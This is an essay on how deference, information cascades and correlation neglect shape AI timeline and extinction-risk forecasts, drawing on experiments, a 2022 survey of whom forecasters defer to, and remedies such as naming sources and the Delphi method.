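Many people have no opinion when they first come to AI, which gives early voices even more influence. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), the weight of an informed person's view depends on how many people in the network are closer to her than to any other informed person, and on how well connected those people are. As a result, a network that would pool everyone's information if they all started with some may use only a fraction of what is available when many start with none. A forecaster with a popular introduction to AI risk could gain influence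 just by reaching people first.

### What happened in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the queue model in 1997 with two urns. One urn contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other contained one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six people in turn drew a ball privately, put it back and announced which urn they thought it was. Each draw had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right urn. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which the draws made them possible, and some led people to the wrong urn. The result shows that people often ignore their own evidence for good reasons, even without pressure from others. But the experiment, with six strangers choosing between two answers, is much closer to the model than a community of forecasters is.

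In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them to give exact numbers in answer to six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they learned nothing about other people's answers for two questions, saw the group's average for two, and saw everyone's answers for two.

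When students saw other people's answers, their own became much more alike, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. It is most central when six of the 12 estimates lie on each side of it, and seeing others' answers reduced the number on the smaller side by about one. Students who saw others' answers still became more confident than students who saw none.

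The students still gained something from each other. If a group's average stays equally accurate while its members' estimates become more alike, the members' own errors must have shrunk on average. Suppose the three forecasters who expected AGI in 2029, 2034 and 2051 each move halfway to their average of 2038, and AGI then arrives in 2036. Their mean squared error falls from 92.7 to 26.2, but their average still misses by two years. Each forecaster had a good reason to listen to the others, but an outsider who consults all three is no better informed than before. She may be worse off, because the three dates now run only from 2033 to 2044, which makes the forecast look more precise.

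Other researchers have doubted the result. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls it surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found that people became more accurate when they received statistics or arguments from others. Lorenz and colleagues themselves report that the groups' error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. They explain that on these kinds of questions most students guessed too low but a few guessed far too high, so seeing the average pulled them upwards, towards the truth.

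Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the pattern of connections affects a group's accuracy. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and compared their answers before and after they saw other people's. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, but were more likely to become less accurate in the centralised networks, where a few people had far more influence.

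Repeated averaging with equal weights can't fully explain the improvement. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and gives them all equal weight, everyone has equal influence and the group's average stays the same. For the average to move towards the truth, people closer to the truth must, on the whole, change their answers less than others do. Suppose one person guesses 300 calories, another guesses 700, and the truth is 400. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, their guesses become 340 and 500, and their average falls from 500 to 420.

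Whether AI forecasters benefit in this way depends on who sticks to their opinions. Discussion will improve the community's estimate if the people who know most change their minds least. But if a prominent forecaster won't change his mind because he is overconfident or has his reputation to protect, discussion will move everyone's estimates towards his mistaken one.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four data sets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on what people believed at the start. The Zurich answers suggest why. The few extremely high guesses distorted the ordinary average so much that it was closer to the truth than a student's first answer only 21% of the time. The geometric mean, which gives much less weight to extremely high guesses, was closer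 77% of the time. Guesses about the date of AGI have a similar shape, because some people expect it in five years and others in five hundred.

Unequal influence can help a group if the most skilled members have more of it. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* reports simulations in which discussion did better than averaging in the long run when members' skill varied, because members learned who performed best and followed them. Averaging did better when members were about equally skilled. Members need results to learn who performs best, and forecasters of AGI or extinction have hardly any.

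### A view passed on without its reasons

In all these models, people pass on a choice or a number, but not the detailed thinking that produced it. This is the first danger on Benson-Tilsen's list. Someone who takes an opinion on trust without that thinking can't use the opinion well to decide what to do or update it correctly when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a two in three chance that investment in AI will keep growing. He gives AGI by 2035 an 80% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so his overall credence is 60%. Then investors pull out, and he moves to 20%. A follower who has only heard "60%" doesn't know that his estimate depended on investment. She stays at 60% until she hears from him again, and the people who heard the number from her may stay there longer. If the forecaster has stopped publishing, they may never learn that he changed his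 estimate.

Someone who adopts an expert's forecast without knowing his reasons might also change her mind when she shouldn't. If news about a shortage of training data alarms her, she can't tell whether the expert had already allowed for it. Two forecasters may both say 60%, one because of investment and the other because he expects AI to speed up its own development. Their followers agree today, but a fall in investment should change the first group's estimate much more than the second's.

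The reasons behind a forecast are easily lost as people repeat it. If each person who repeats it has an 80% chance of mentioning the condition about investment, only about 41% of people who hear the forecast fifth-hand, after four repetitions, will hear the condition too. Even someone who wants to check the argument may then have trouble finding it.

Followers also have to guess what a leader believes when he hasn't told them directly. Benson-Tilsen points out that they may infer the wrong beliefs from his behaviour, or adopt a position he takes only in public. A listener who treats Hassabis's deliberately urgent remarks as a forecast may end up more worried than Hassabis is, and can pass that worry on as Hassabis's opinion.

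Deference also reduces how much new evidence a community gets. People who expect to adopt the leader's view whatever they find have little reason to investigate. Benson-Tilsen doesn't conclude that people should stop deferring, because he thinks the world is too complicated for that.

### Other reasons why people agree

A community in which nearly everyone expects AGI soon isn't necessarily in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues list several other causes of uniform behaviour, including punishment of dissenters and a wish to be like others. *A normative theory of luck* similarly distinguishes people who follow a crowd because they think it knows more from people who conform because they feel uncomfortable standing apart.

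Anonymous surveys can help to distinguish a cascade from conformity. Someone in a cascade believes what the crowd believes and so gives the same answer in private, while someone who conforms for fear of losing a grant or her friends may give a different one. But if she conforms for long enough, she may come to believe what she says, and a survey would no longer detect the pressure that started it. Conformity also tends to become harder to break as more people join, because each new member adds to the pressure. In a strict cascade, new members add neither pressure nor evidence, so modest evidence can still end it.

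In an echo chamber, people hear mostly from those who already agree with them, so even if they weigh what they hear sensibly, they miss other views and evidence. The people in the queue, by contrast, see every earlier choice. Echo chambers can also preserve differences between groups. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* proposes that people's preference for certain sources can keep a population's opinions diverse, even while social influence makes them more alike. If safety researchers and sceptical machine-learning professors each talk mainly among themselves, they may stay far apart, whereas a single cascade would bring everyone to the same view.

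People may also agree because the evidence is strong. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they can check one another's calculations, and most of them would notice a serious error. To tell this kind of agreement from a cascade, an outsider needs to know how people reached their view and whether someone with contrary evidence would have said so, not just how many people agree.

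Even in an experiment, seeing people make the same choice isn't enough to show that they are in a cascade. In a cascade, no private evidence a person might receive would change her choice. People may also herd, which means they all make the same choice but unusually strong private evidence would still have changed someone's mind. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by giving participants private evidence of continuously varying strength and measuring their beliefs as well as their choices.

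Researchers seldom have this kind of information about the AI community. When many people shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic, the report may have broken a cascade, started a new one or simply given well-informed people strong evidence. Their new dates would look much the same in each case. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know what these people privately believed beforehand, how many had read the report, and how many had only heard that others were changing their minds.

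## Mistaking repeated opinions for independent ones

Someone who hears the same forecast from many people usually can't tell how each of them came to believe it. She may treat their opinions as independent when most of them are repeating one person. Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. It makes her more confident than the evidence justifies, even if that person forecasts well.

### A guru and his followers

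Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a newcomer gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The guru tells her it will arrive by then. She thinks he is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, so she multiplies her odds by 3 and gets 1 to 3, or 25%.

Nine followers then tell her the same thing. If she treats all ten reports as separate evidence of equal strength, she multiplies her original odds by 3 ten times and gets 6,561 to 1, or 99.98%. But the followers would have agreed with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so her probability should still be 25%.

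Goldman's argument uses the rule for combining two reports. The guru's report and one follower's report together multiply the odds by:

[P(guru says yes | true) / P(guru says yes | false)] × [P(follower agrees | guru says yes, true) / P(follower agrees | guru says yes, false)]

The guru's ratio is 3, but the follower's is 1 because he is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. It would also be 1 if he agreed 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate was the same in both cases. A follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru is therefore worth listening to only if he disagrees more often when the guru is wrong.

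A follower may be more likely to agree with a guru when the guru is right, either because he has evidence of his own or because he checks the guru's reasons for mistakes. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student, Chad, who copies his classmate Beth's answer in a logic exam and then checks it, with a 50% chance of correcting any mistake. Suppose Beth gets five out of six yes-or-no questions right, and Chad never changes a correct answer. The odds that Beth's answer is right are 5 to 1 before anyone looks at Chad's. If he agrees with her, they rise to 10 to 1, because he always agrees with a right answer but only half the time with a wrong one. They would have risen to 25 to 1 if a student as good as Beth had worked alone and reached the same answer.

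When someone checks a forecaster's argument about AGI and agrees with it, how much evidence their agreement adds depends on how likely they were to find a mistake. A beginner is unlikely to find one, so a beginner's agreement adds very little.

The larger of two opposing groups may therefore have the weaker case. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do, so he says a novice would have no reason to side with creationists even if they outnumbered the scientists.

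### Can a blind follower add anything?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that counting how many people hold an opinion is often a bad way to judge it, but denies that a blind follower's opinion is always worthless. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning using weather forecasting. People who are bad at forecasting the weather may still be good at judging forecasters, because they know whose forecasts have come true. If several sensible people trust the same meteorologist, a newcomer has more reason to trust her too.

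This seems right, but it limits how much the followers can add. Suppose the newcomer thinks the guru is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50%. On average he is right 70%, so his forecast multiplies her odds by 7/3 and raises her probability from 10% to about 21%. If his followers convince her that he is definitely a good forecaster, his forecast multiplies her original odds by 9 instead, which raises her probability to 50%. More followers couldn't raise it any further, because they are all vouching for the same forecast.

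Coady's argument is also weaker for AGI than for the weather. The meteorologist's followers may have seen hundreds of her forecasts succeed or fail, but nobody has yet seen a forecast of AGI's arrival come true. Many of the guru's followers may have chosen him because he already had followers.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey doubts that anyone can define the kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless. If Chad gives the same answer as Beth, Lackey points out that his agreement is some evidence if he checked her answer, or even if he considered whether she was reliable before copying it. If he did neither, Lackey thinks he is too irrational to count as Beth's equal, and this explains why we should ignore him without any appeal to dependence.

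Barnett defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew how both people form their beliefs could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. This definition explains Lackey's cases. If we don't know whether Chad considers Beth reliable, we can't be sure he will copy her, so we learn something from his agreement. But if we already know that he trusts her and will copy her, his answer gives us no more reason to believe her than we had without it.

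A newcomer might know that 50 of her acquaintances trust a certain forecaster. Their trust may be a reason to take him seriously. But once she has taken that into account and knows his predicted date for AGI, she learns nothing more from hearing each of them repeat it.

### Agreement between people who have never met

Opinions can be dependent even if nobody copied anybody. Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Each is right 90% of the time and impossible to misapply. Millions of people use the strut and one person uses the head. When they disagree about a chicken, an onlooker should think both answers equally likely. The millions may have discovered their method separately, but they all give the same answer for any given chicken, so hearing all of them is no more informative than hearing one.

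Forecasters who extend the same graph of AI's progress are in a similar position. Ten of them may never read each other's work, but if the trend breaks, they will all be wrong.

People can also be more accurate than everyone they copy and still add no new information. In another of Barnett's examples, somebody asks three good logicians who worked separately and adopts the majority's answer. She may well be right more often than any of them, but a person who already knows their three answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, a newsletter that averages five published forecasts of AGI may be excellent reading, but it isn't a sixth independent forecast.

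People's forecasts can differ without being independent. Barnett describes a student who rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, but the uncertainty comes from the die rather than from logic. If one person hears a forecaster say 2040 and repeats it as "the late 2030s", while another remembers it as "around 2042", their dates differ for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

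### The effective number of opinions

Most opinions are only partly independent of each other. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, written ρ, measures how dependent they are. It is 0 if knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If half of the variance in each forecaster's error comes from a source both share, and the other half is independent, ρ is 0.5.

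Suppose n forecasters are right on average, their errors have the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of their average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that the n overlapping ones are worth:

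effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty opinions correlated at 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As more people join, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never passes it.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

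Even a low correlation between experts' errors makes a large survey much less informative than it looks. If the correlation is 0.2, three hundred experts provide about as much information as five independent ones.

An outsider's opinion can therefore deserve far more weight than a head count would give it. Suppose ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 expect AGI in 2030 on average. An eleventh, who is as accurate as each of them but has a different background and unrelated errors, expects it in 2045. The ten count as 10/8.2, or about 1.22, independent opinions. The outsider should therefore get 1/2.22 of the weight, or 45%, which makes the best combined date about 2037. A simple average of all eleven would give the outsider 9% of the weight and put the date at 2031.

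People's opinions can be independent even when they agree, as long as their errors are unrelated. Two students who each get five out of six yes-or-no questions right will give the same answer 72% of the time even if they work separately, because both are usually right.

Nobody can measure ρ directly for AGI forecasts, because nobody knows their errors yet. In the persuasion tournament, most participants erred in the same direction on shorter-range questions about AI. That suggests a high correlation, though one period of surprisingly fast progress can't show how high it usually is.

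### Why AI forecasters tend to err together

Copying is the most obvious reason forecasters share errors, but they also make the same errors because they use the same model, read the same things or entered the field for the same reasons. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who agree on a diagnosis. They may have talked to each other, used the same test results or had similar training. The patient hears the same diagnosis in each case, but what she should do next depends on why they agree. A new test would expose an error in the old results, but it might not help if both doctors were trained to misread it.

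Selection into the field is harder to notice, because it can produce agreement among people who have all thought for themselves. Suppose 1,000 people carefully read the case that AI could cause human extinction, and it convinces 100 of them. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, as do 1% of the other 900. The field then has 50 members who accept the case and 9 who don't. A newcomer who surveys the field will find that about 85% of its members accept the case, although it convinced only 10% of the people who read it.

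This doesn't show that the field is wrong, because people who spend years on a question may learn things that those who left never did. Selection also works in the other direction. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to become a machine-learning professor or join a company that builds it, so a survey of those groups may understate how many well-informed people are worried.

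Goldman adds that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. A novice who asked a second expert in the same field would then hear the same exaggeration.

### Do people notice shared sources?

The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated a hidden number using signals from four computers, each right on average but imprecise. Some participants saw the four signals. Others saw computer A's signal and three reports, each averaging A's signal with one other computer's. This second group knew how the reports worked and could recover all four signals with simple arithmetic.

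Suppose A's signal is 600 and the others are all 200. The four signals average 300, but participants who get the reports see 600, 400, 400 and 400. If they average these, they get 450, because A now has five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Many participants made this mistake to some extent, so their estimates moved too far towards A, while others corrected for it. Most could do the arithmetic. Their main difficulty was noticing that the reports needed correcting, and drawing their attention to the original signals helped a lot.

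In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had people read several articles that supported the same claim. The articles either drew on different original sources or all relied on a single one. Readers were about equally confident in the claim in both cases, even when they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more convincing.

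Later experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes suggest that readers may have been unsure whether the different sources were independent. People gave independence more weight when the researchers made it clear. This makes the readers look more sensible, but it is little reassurance about AI, where it is seldom clear who relied on whom.

Pilditch and colleagues report that people generally overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, though they seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. People can also discount dependent sources too much. If Chad, who nearly always copies Beth, checks her answer and gives a different one, Beth almost certainly made a mistake. Similarly, when a forecaster's loyal follower publicly disagrees with him about AGI and explains why, a newcomer should give her criticism more attention than another critic's.

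Even a careful newcomer has no exact method for combining the opinions she hears. Pilditch and colleagues show that the standard tools for combining evidence by Bayes' rule work well for a few sources but fail even for a small social network, where the people she listens to also listen to each other. They argue that this is a limit on what the tools can represent, so faster computers wouldn't remove it. The formula for the effective number of opinions avoids this problem only by assuming that every pair of opinions is equally correlated.

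### Whom people deferred to in 2022

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people who worried about AI were making this mistake about timelines. It had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, but he thought few had formed an independent impression and people rarely said where their timelines came from. They might all be updating on each other's views when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. Clarke feared they would become too sure of their timelines, and that the community would think the question was more or less settled because everybody kept hearing the same answers. He also expected groups of friends to converge on similar timelines for no good reason.

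A commenter on his post had tried to trace such a belief. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis. AI reached that level about a year later, as Hassabis had predicted. The dozen people had added little to Hassabis's forecast beyond their trust in him, but a newcomer who ignored it because everyone was repeating it would have been wrong.

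Another commenter thought that people often defer without realising it. Someone hears technical reasons why AGI is a certain number of years away and believes they persuaded her, when in fact she was persuaded by her respect for the speaker. Even if she did weigh the reasons, she heard only those the speaker chose to mention, and she may have sought him out because she already expected to agree. Two people who each think they have examined the arguments may therefore have examined the same one-sided selection.

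Clarke's "ten or so" was a guess, so in October 2022 he ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines. Anyone could take part, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong did. They ranked the three people they deferred to most, and could include themselves if they relied on their own impressions.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, each named at least about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same people on top.

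Because some of these people's views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, the organisers also grouped the answers into clusters. One contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's main report, another contained Yudkowsky and his institute, and a third contained only Kokotajlo. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had consulted closer to one or two independent opinions than three.

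The survey partly supports Clarke's worry, since a handful of people dominated the answers. But he found more variety than he had expected, and more people who said they relied on themselves. They may have overstated their independence, because this community admires people who have their own views. One respondent later admitted that he might have been too eager to claim a view of his own. He said his opinion owed a lot to Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years, which had reached him through the people around him. He said he would have given those forecasts less weight if he had been seeing them for the first time.

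The survey's 91 respondents were volunteers on two websites, so the results are a limited basis for generalising. The survey had no question about how much weight respondents gave each person they named, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much checking turns deference into an independent impression. Some of the people named less often may also have been deferring to those named more often, in which case timelines had even fewer original sources than the answers suggest. The survey is now mainly a historical record, because the methods and the leading forecasters have changed a great deal since 2022.

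### One report behind many forecasts

The report that the organisers put in Cotra's cluster, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, shows how one piece of work can lie behind many people's dates. Cotra published it as a draft in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in roughly three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, by comparison with biology. One estimate uses the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another uses all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Others fall between these and start from the size of the brain or the genome.
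2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, how quickly computation will get cheaper and how much someone will be willing to spend.
3. Find the probability, for each year, that somebody can afford enough.

Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. Her report was sensible to rely on because it was long, careful and open about its assumptions, and it came with a spreadsheet in which readers could change the numbers. Karnofsky drew heavily on it in 2021 when he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060. A reader who treated the two forecasts as independent support for a mid-century date was therefore mostly counting the same report twice.

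Even people who disagreed with Cotra often used her method. One of Clarke's suggested answers for people reporting their timelines was that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030. Someone who did this added their own judgement but kept any error in the numbers they didn't change.

One of those numbers was Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, later estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but everyone who kept Cotra's assumption was probably wrong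 in the same direction.

Cotra soon revised her own forecast, and in August 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. In a conversation published in November 2023, she expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in about 13 years, or around 2036, though her report had forecast a different event. By then, people still citing her for 2050 were giving a date more than a decade later than her own estimate.

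By 2026 the report had lost most of its direct influence on short timelines, and METR's measurements had taken over much of its role. The measurements are better in one respect, because METR measures what existing systems can do. But many forecasters use them, so a flaw in METR's set of tasks would mislead all of those forecasters.

### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022, declaring that humanity was not going to survive and should aim to die with a little more dignity. The essay mostly stated this conclusion without arguing for it in detail. Garfinkel took the alarm it caused as a sign that many people were deferring to Yudkowsky, because an essay with few new arguments should hardly have affected people who relied on their own assessment of the arguments.

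That is reasonable, but a reader can be upset without changing her mind. If she already put the risk at 30%, she might still be shaken to see a leader of the field give up. Changing her estimate because a well-informed researcher has lost hope isn't necessarily a mistake. But she would be wrong to count the despair of ten friends who have read the same essay as ten more reasons for her own.

Another explanation is that people became more worried because AI was improving. Within a week of the essay, Google presented PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which drew convincing pictures from written descriptions. Someone who shortened her timelines that April could have been responding to Yudkowsky, to these systems or to both, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

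But the new systems were much better evidence about timelines than about extinction. The fast progress they showed is a good reason to move a forecast of AGI from 2050 to 2040, but they didn't show much about whether anyone could control it. If a reader's P(doom) rose from 10% to 90% that month, most of the rise probably came from Yudkowsky or from people who had read him, so Garfinkel's explanation is stronger for views about extinction than for views about timelines.

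Shared evidence also explains better than deference why the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament later came to expect much faster AI progress. They were clearly not copying the experts, and they changed their minds only after resisting that view for years and seeing AI repeatedly beat their forecasts. Nobody's views on extinction have been tested in a comparable way, and the people who think it very likely are concentrated in a community whose members know and read each other.

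Even if people converged because the evidence did, their opinions are not separate pieces of evidence. Twenty forecasters who move their dates to 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic may all be responding sensibly, but if METR has misjudged how fast Anthropic is progressing, all twenty will be wrong. A newcomer should count METR's estimate once, then ask what each forecaster knew that wasn't in it.

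## How a group can correct for deference

Members of a group can make a habit of saying where their numbers came from, so that a newcomer can count a shared source only once. The group can also collect estimates before members talk, test members' accuracy, reward criticism, or divide its money and time so that they don't all depend on a single estimate. Researchers have tested some of these remedies carefully, but mostly on questions that are far easier to check than when AGI will arrive.

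### Saying whose view it is

Clarke proposes the easiest remedy in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. People who give a timeline should say whom they are following and how, and people who ask for one should also ask how the person arrived at it. It is fine to answer that you follow Cotra because nobody else seems to have thought about it as much, or that you have no view of your own and don't know whom to trust. Clarke adds that people who don't discuss how they defer never have to check whether their method makes sense.

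Benson-Tilsen, who wants people to defer more gracefully, gives an example from his own career. If someone asked him around 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would explain how it might help researchers understand and shape an AI's values. That was a real reason, but he now wishes he had begun by saying he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He suspects that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. If researchers had named Yudkowsky as their reason, critics could have checked whether he held the view and argued with him, instead of facing a consensus that nobody in particular had to defend.

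One reader worried that this would let people avoid giving the best argument for beliefs they act on. Benson-Tilsen suggested that people give both the cause of their belief and the best argument for it. For example, a student could say that she expects AGI by 2032 mainly because a forecaster she trusts does, and that the best argument she knows is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks.

Enke and Zimmermann's experiment offers indirect support, because participants corrected for shared signals much better once the researchers drew their attention to the original ones. This doesn't show that such a norm would make a community's forecasts more accurate. People may also be reluctant to follow it, because admitting that you have no view of your own is embarrassing in a community that admires independent thinkers. A commenter on Clarke's post had spent the previous year asking people online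 whom they deferred to, and complained that they didn't answer.

People can find it hard to keep an independent impression separate from an all-things-considered belief, even when they try. One forecaster says he usually states probabilities close to his independent impression, to avoid starting deference cascades. But he formed that impression by talking to many other people, so he can't fully remove their influence. When he takes their opinions into account, his range gets a little wider and his median a little later.

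The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, pointed out that people also reject experts as a group. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who dislike his views may become more confident that AGI is near. Miller thinks the AI safety community also ignores whole fields that might be relevant, such as the history of technology. A full report of someone's timeline would therefore include whose opinions they have discounted and why.

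Naming a source makes an error easier to find, but someone still has to examine the source's reasons to correct it. If every researcher in 2016 had said "because Yudkowsky thinks so" and then gone back to decision theory, the field would have neglected public persuasion just as much.

### Speaking only for oneself

Larsen goes further than Clarke. He thinks people should generally give their own assessment without adjusting for other people's views, even if this makes them less accurate on average. In his view, people who constantly adjust to each other have fewer new ideas and understand their beliefs less clearly than the person who first held them.

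A small model shows the trade-off. Suppose ten people forecast AGI, their errors are unrelated with a variance of 1, and one of the ten is famous. If everyone reports their own forecast, the average has an expected squared error of 0.1. Now suppose the other nine each move halfway to the famous forecast before reporting. The average then gives him 55% of the weight and everyone else 5% each, and its expected squared error is:

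0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

The group's average has become more than three times worse. But each follower's report has improved, because averaging two independent forecasts reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. Deference therefore helps a listener who hears only one of the nine followers but hurts one who hears all ten people.

Deference makes the group's average slightly less accurate even if the famous forecaster's typical error is half as large as everyone else's. The average then has an expected squared error of about 0.093 without deference and 0.098 with it. With separate reports, a listener who knows how accurate the famous forecaster is can reduce the error to 0.077 by giving him 4/13 of the weight.

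The critic who defended superforecasters against Larsen agreed that deference cascades are harmful but doubted that this remedy prevents groupthink. A close-knit community influences what its members read, which objections they look for and what seems plausible to them at first. Ten people can therefore each give a sincere assessment and still share an error. In the model, if the errors of the ten forecasts are correlated at 0.5, the average has an expected squared error of 0.55 even though nobody has deferred.

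The critic would prefer people to say which parts of their view are their own and argue from those, but to take other people's views into account when they act. This seems better than Larsen's rule for most groups, because it preserves the separate assessments he wants and still lets someone who hears only one member ask for that member's more accurate number.

Learning some of the arguments is worthwhile even for people who intend to defer. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* describes a half-serious plan to assign a forecaster to each face of a die, roll it, and build a career around the chosen forecaster's timeline. It rejects the plan on the grounds that there is no neutral way to defer. Someone who chooses superforecasters over the heads of AI companies has already decided that calibration matters more than inside information, which is hard to judge without knowing something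 about AI.

### Counting sources instead of people

Once people name their sources, a group can count each source's estimate once when it takes an average, instead of counting it again for every person who repeats it. Suppose twelve people estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Seven repeat one researcher's 90%, three repeat another's 10%, and two worked out their own estimates of 20% and 40%.

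- Average by head: (7 × 90 + 3 × 10 + 20 + 40) / 12 = 60%
- Average by source: (90 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 40%

If seventy newcomers join and all repeat the 90%, the average by head rises to 86%, while the average by source stays at 40%.

This assumes that followers add no evidence, which Coady would dispute. If the seven know the field well and each had good reasons to trust the first researcher, his view may deserve more than a quarter of the weight. Giving it twice the weight of any other source would raise the average to 50%.

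The result also depends on what counts as one source. If the three people who say 10% have each checked the argument and now regard the estimate as their own, there are six sources and the average falls to 30%. If the 10% and the 20% both rest on the same survey, the group might merge them into a single 15%, making the average 48%. The formula for the effective number of opinions can account for such partial overlap, but someone has to guess the correlations.

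A member who wants a particular answer can move the group toward it by counting the sources on her own side as separate and those on the other side as one. Everyone also has a reason to exaggerate their own independence. The group could reduce both problems by deciding who shares a source before anyone sees the estimates.

Counting by source also ignores any views the ten followers formed themselves. The group can ask each of them what she would say if she had never heard of the researcher, though some will have followed him for so long that they can't tell.

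### Estimating before talking

Groups can also stop a prominent member from influencing the others before they have answered. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the 1950s. Participants answer privately, then a coordinator shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons. Participants revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to somebody's status and lets people change their minds without losing face.

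In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody has been able to check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

Other studies have used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them and found that Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate individuals in 12 studies, worse in 2 and equally well in 2. Delphi groups did better than groups that simply talked in 5 studies, worse in 1 and equally well in 2. This is fairly good evidence for the method, although many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions.

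The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds open discussion between two private rounds of estimates. For each quantity, a participant gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies in the range. The organisers then stretch or shrink the ranges so that they all represent the same level of confidence. Suppose someone's best guess for AGI is 2036 and she is 60% confident it will arrive between 2030 and 2050. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 2027 to 2057.

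Members discuss what the question means and what evidence they have, but they don't have to agree. They then answer again in private, and the organisers average the second answers. When Burgman and colleagues used a procedure like this in their workshops, the group's average matched or beat the most highly regarded person's answers almost every time.

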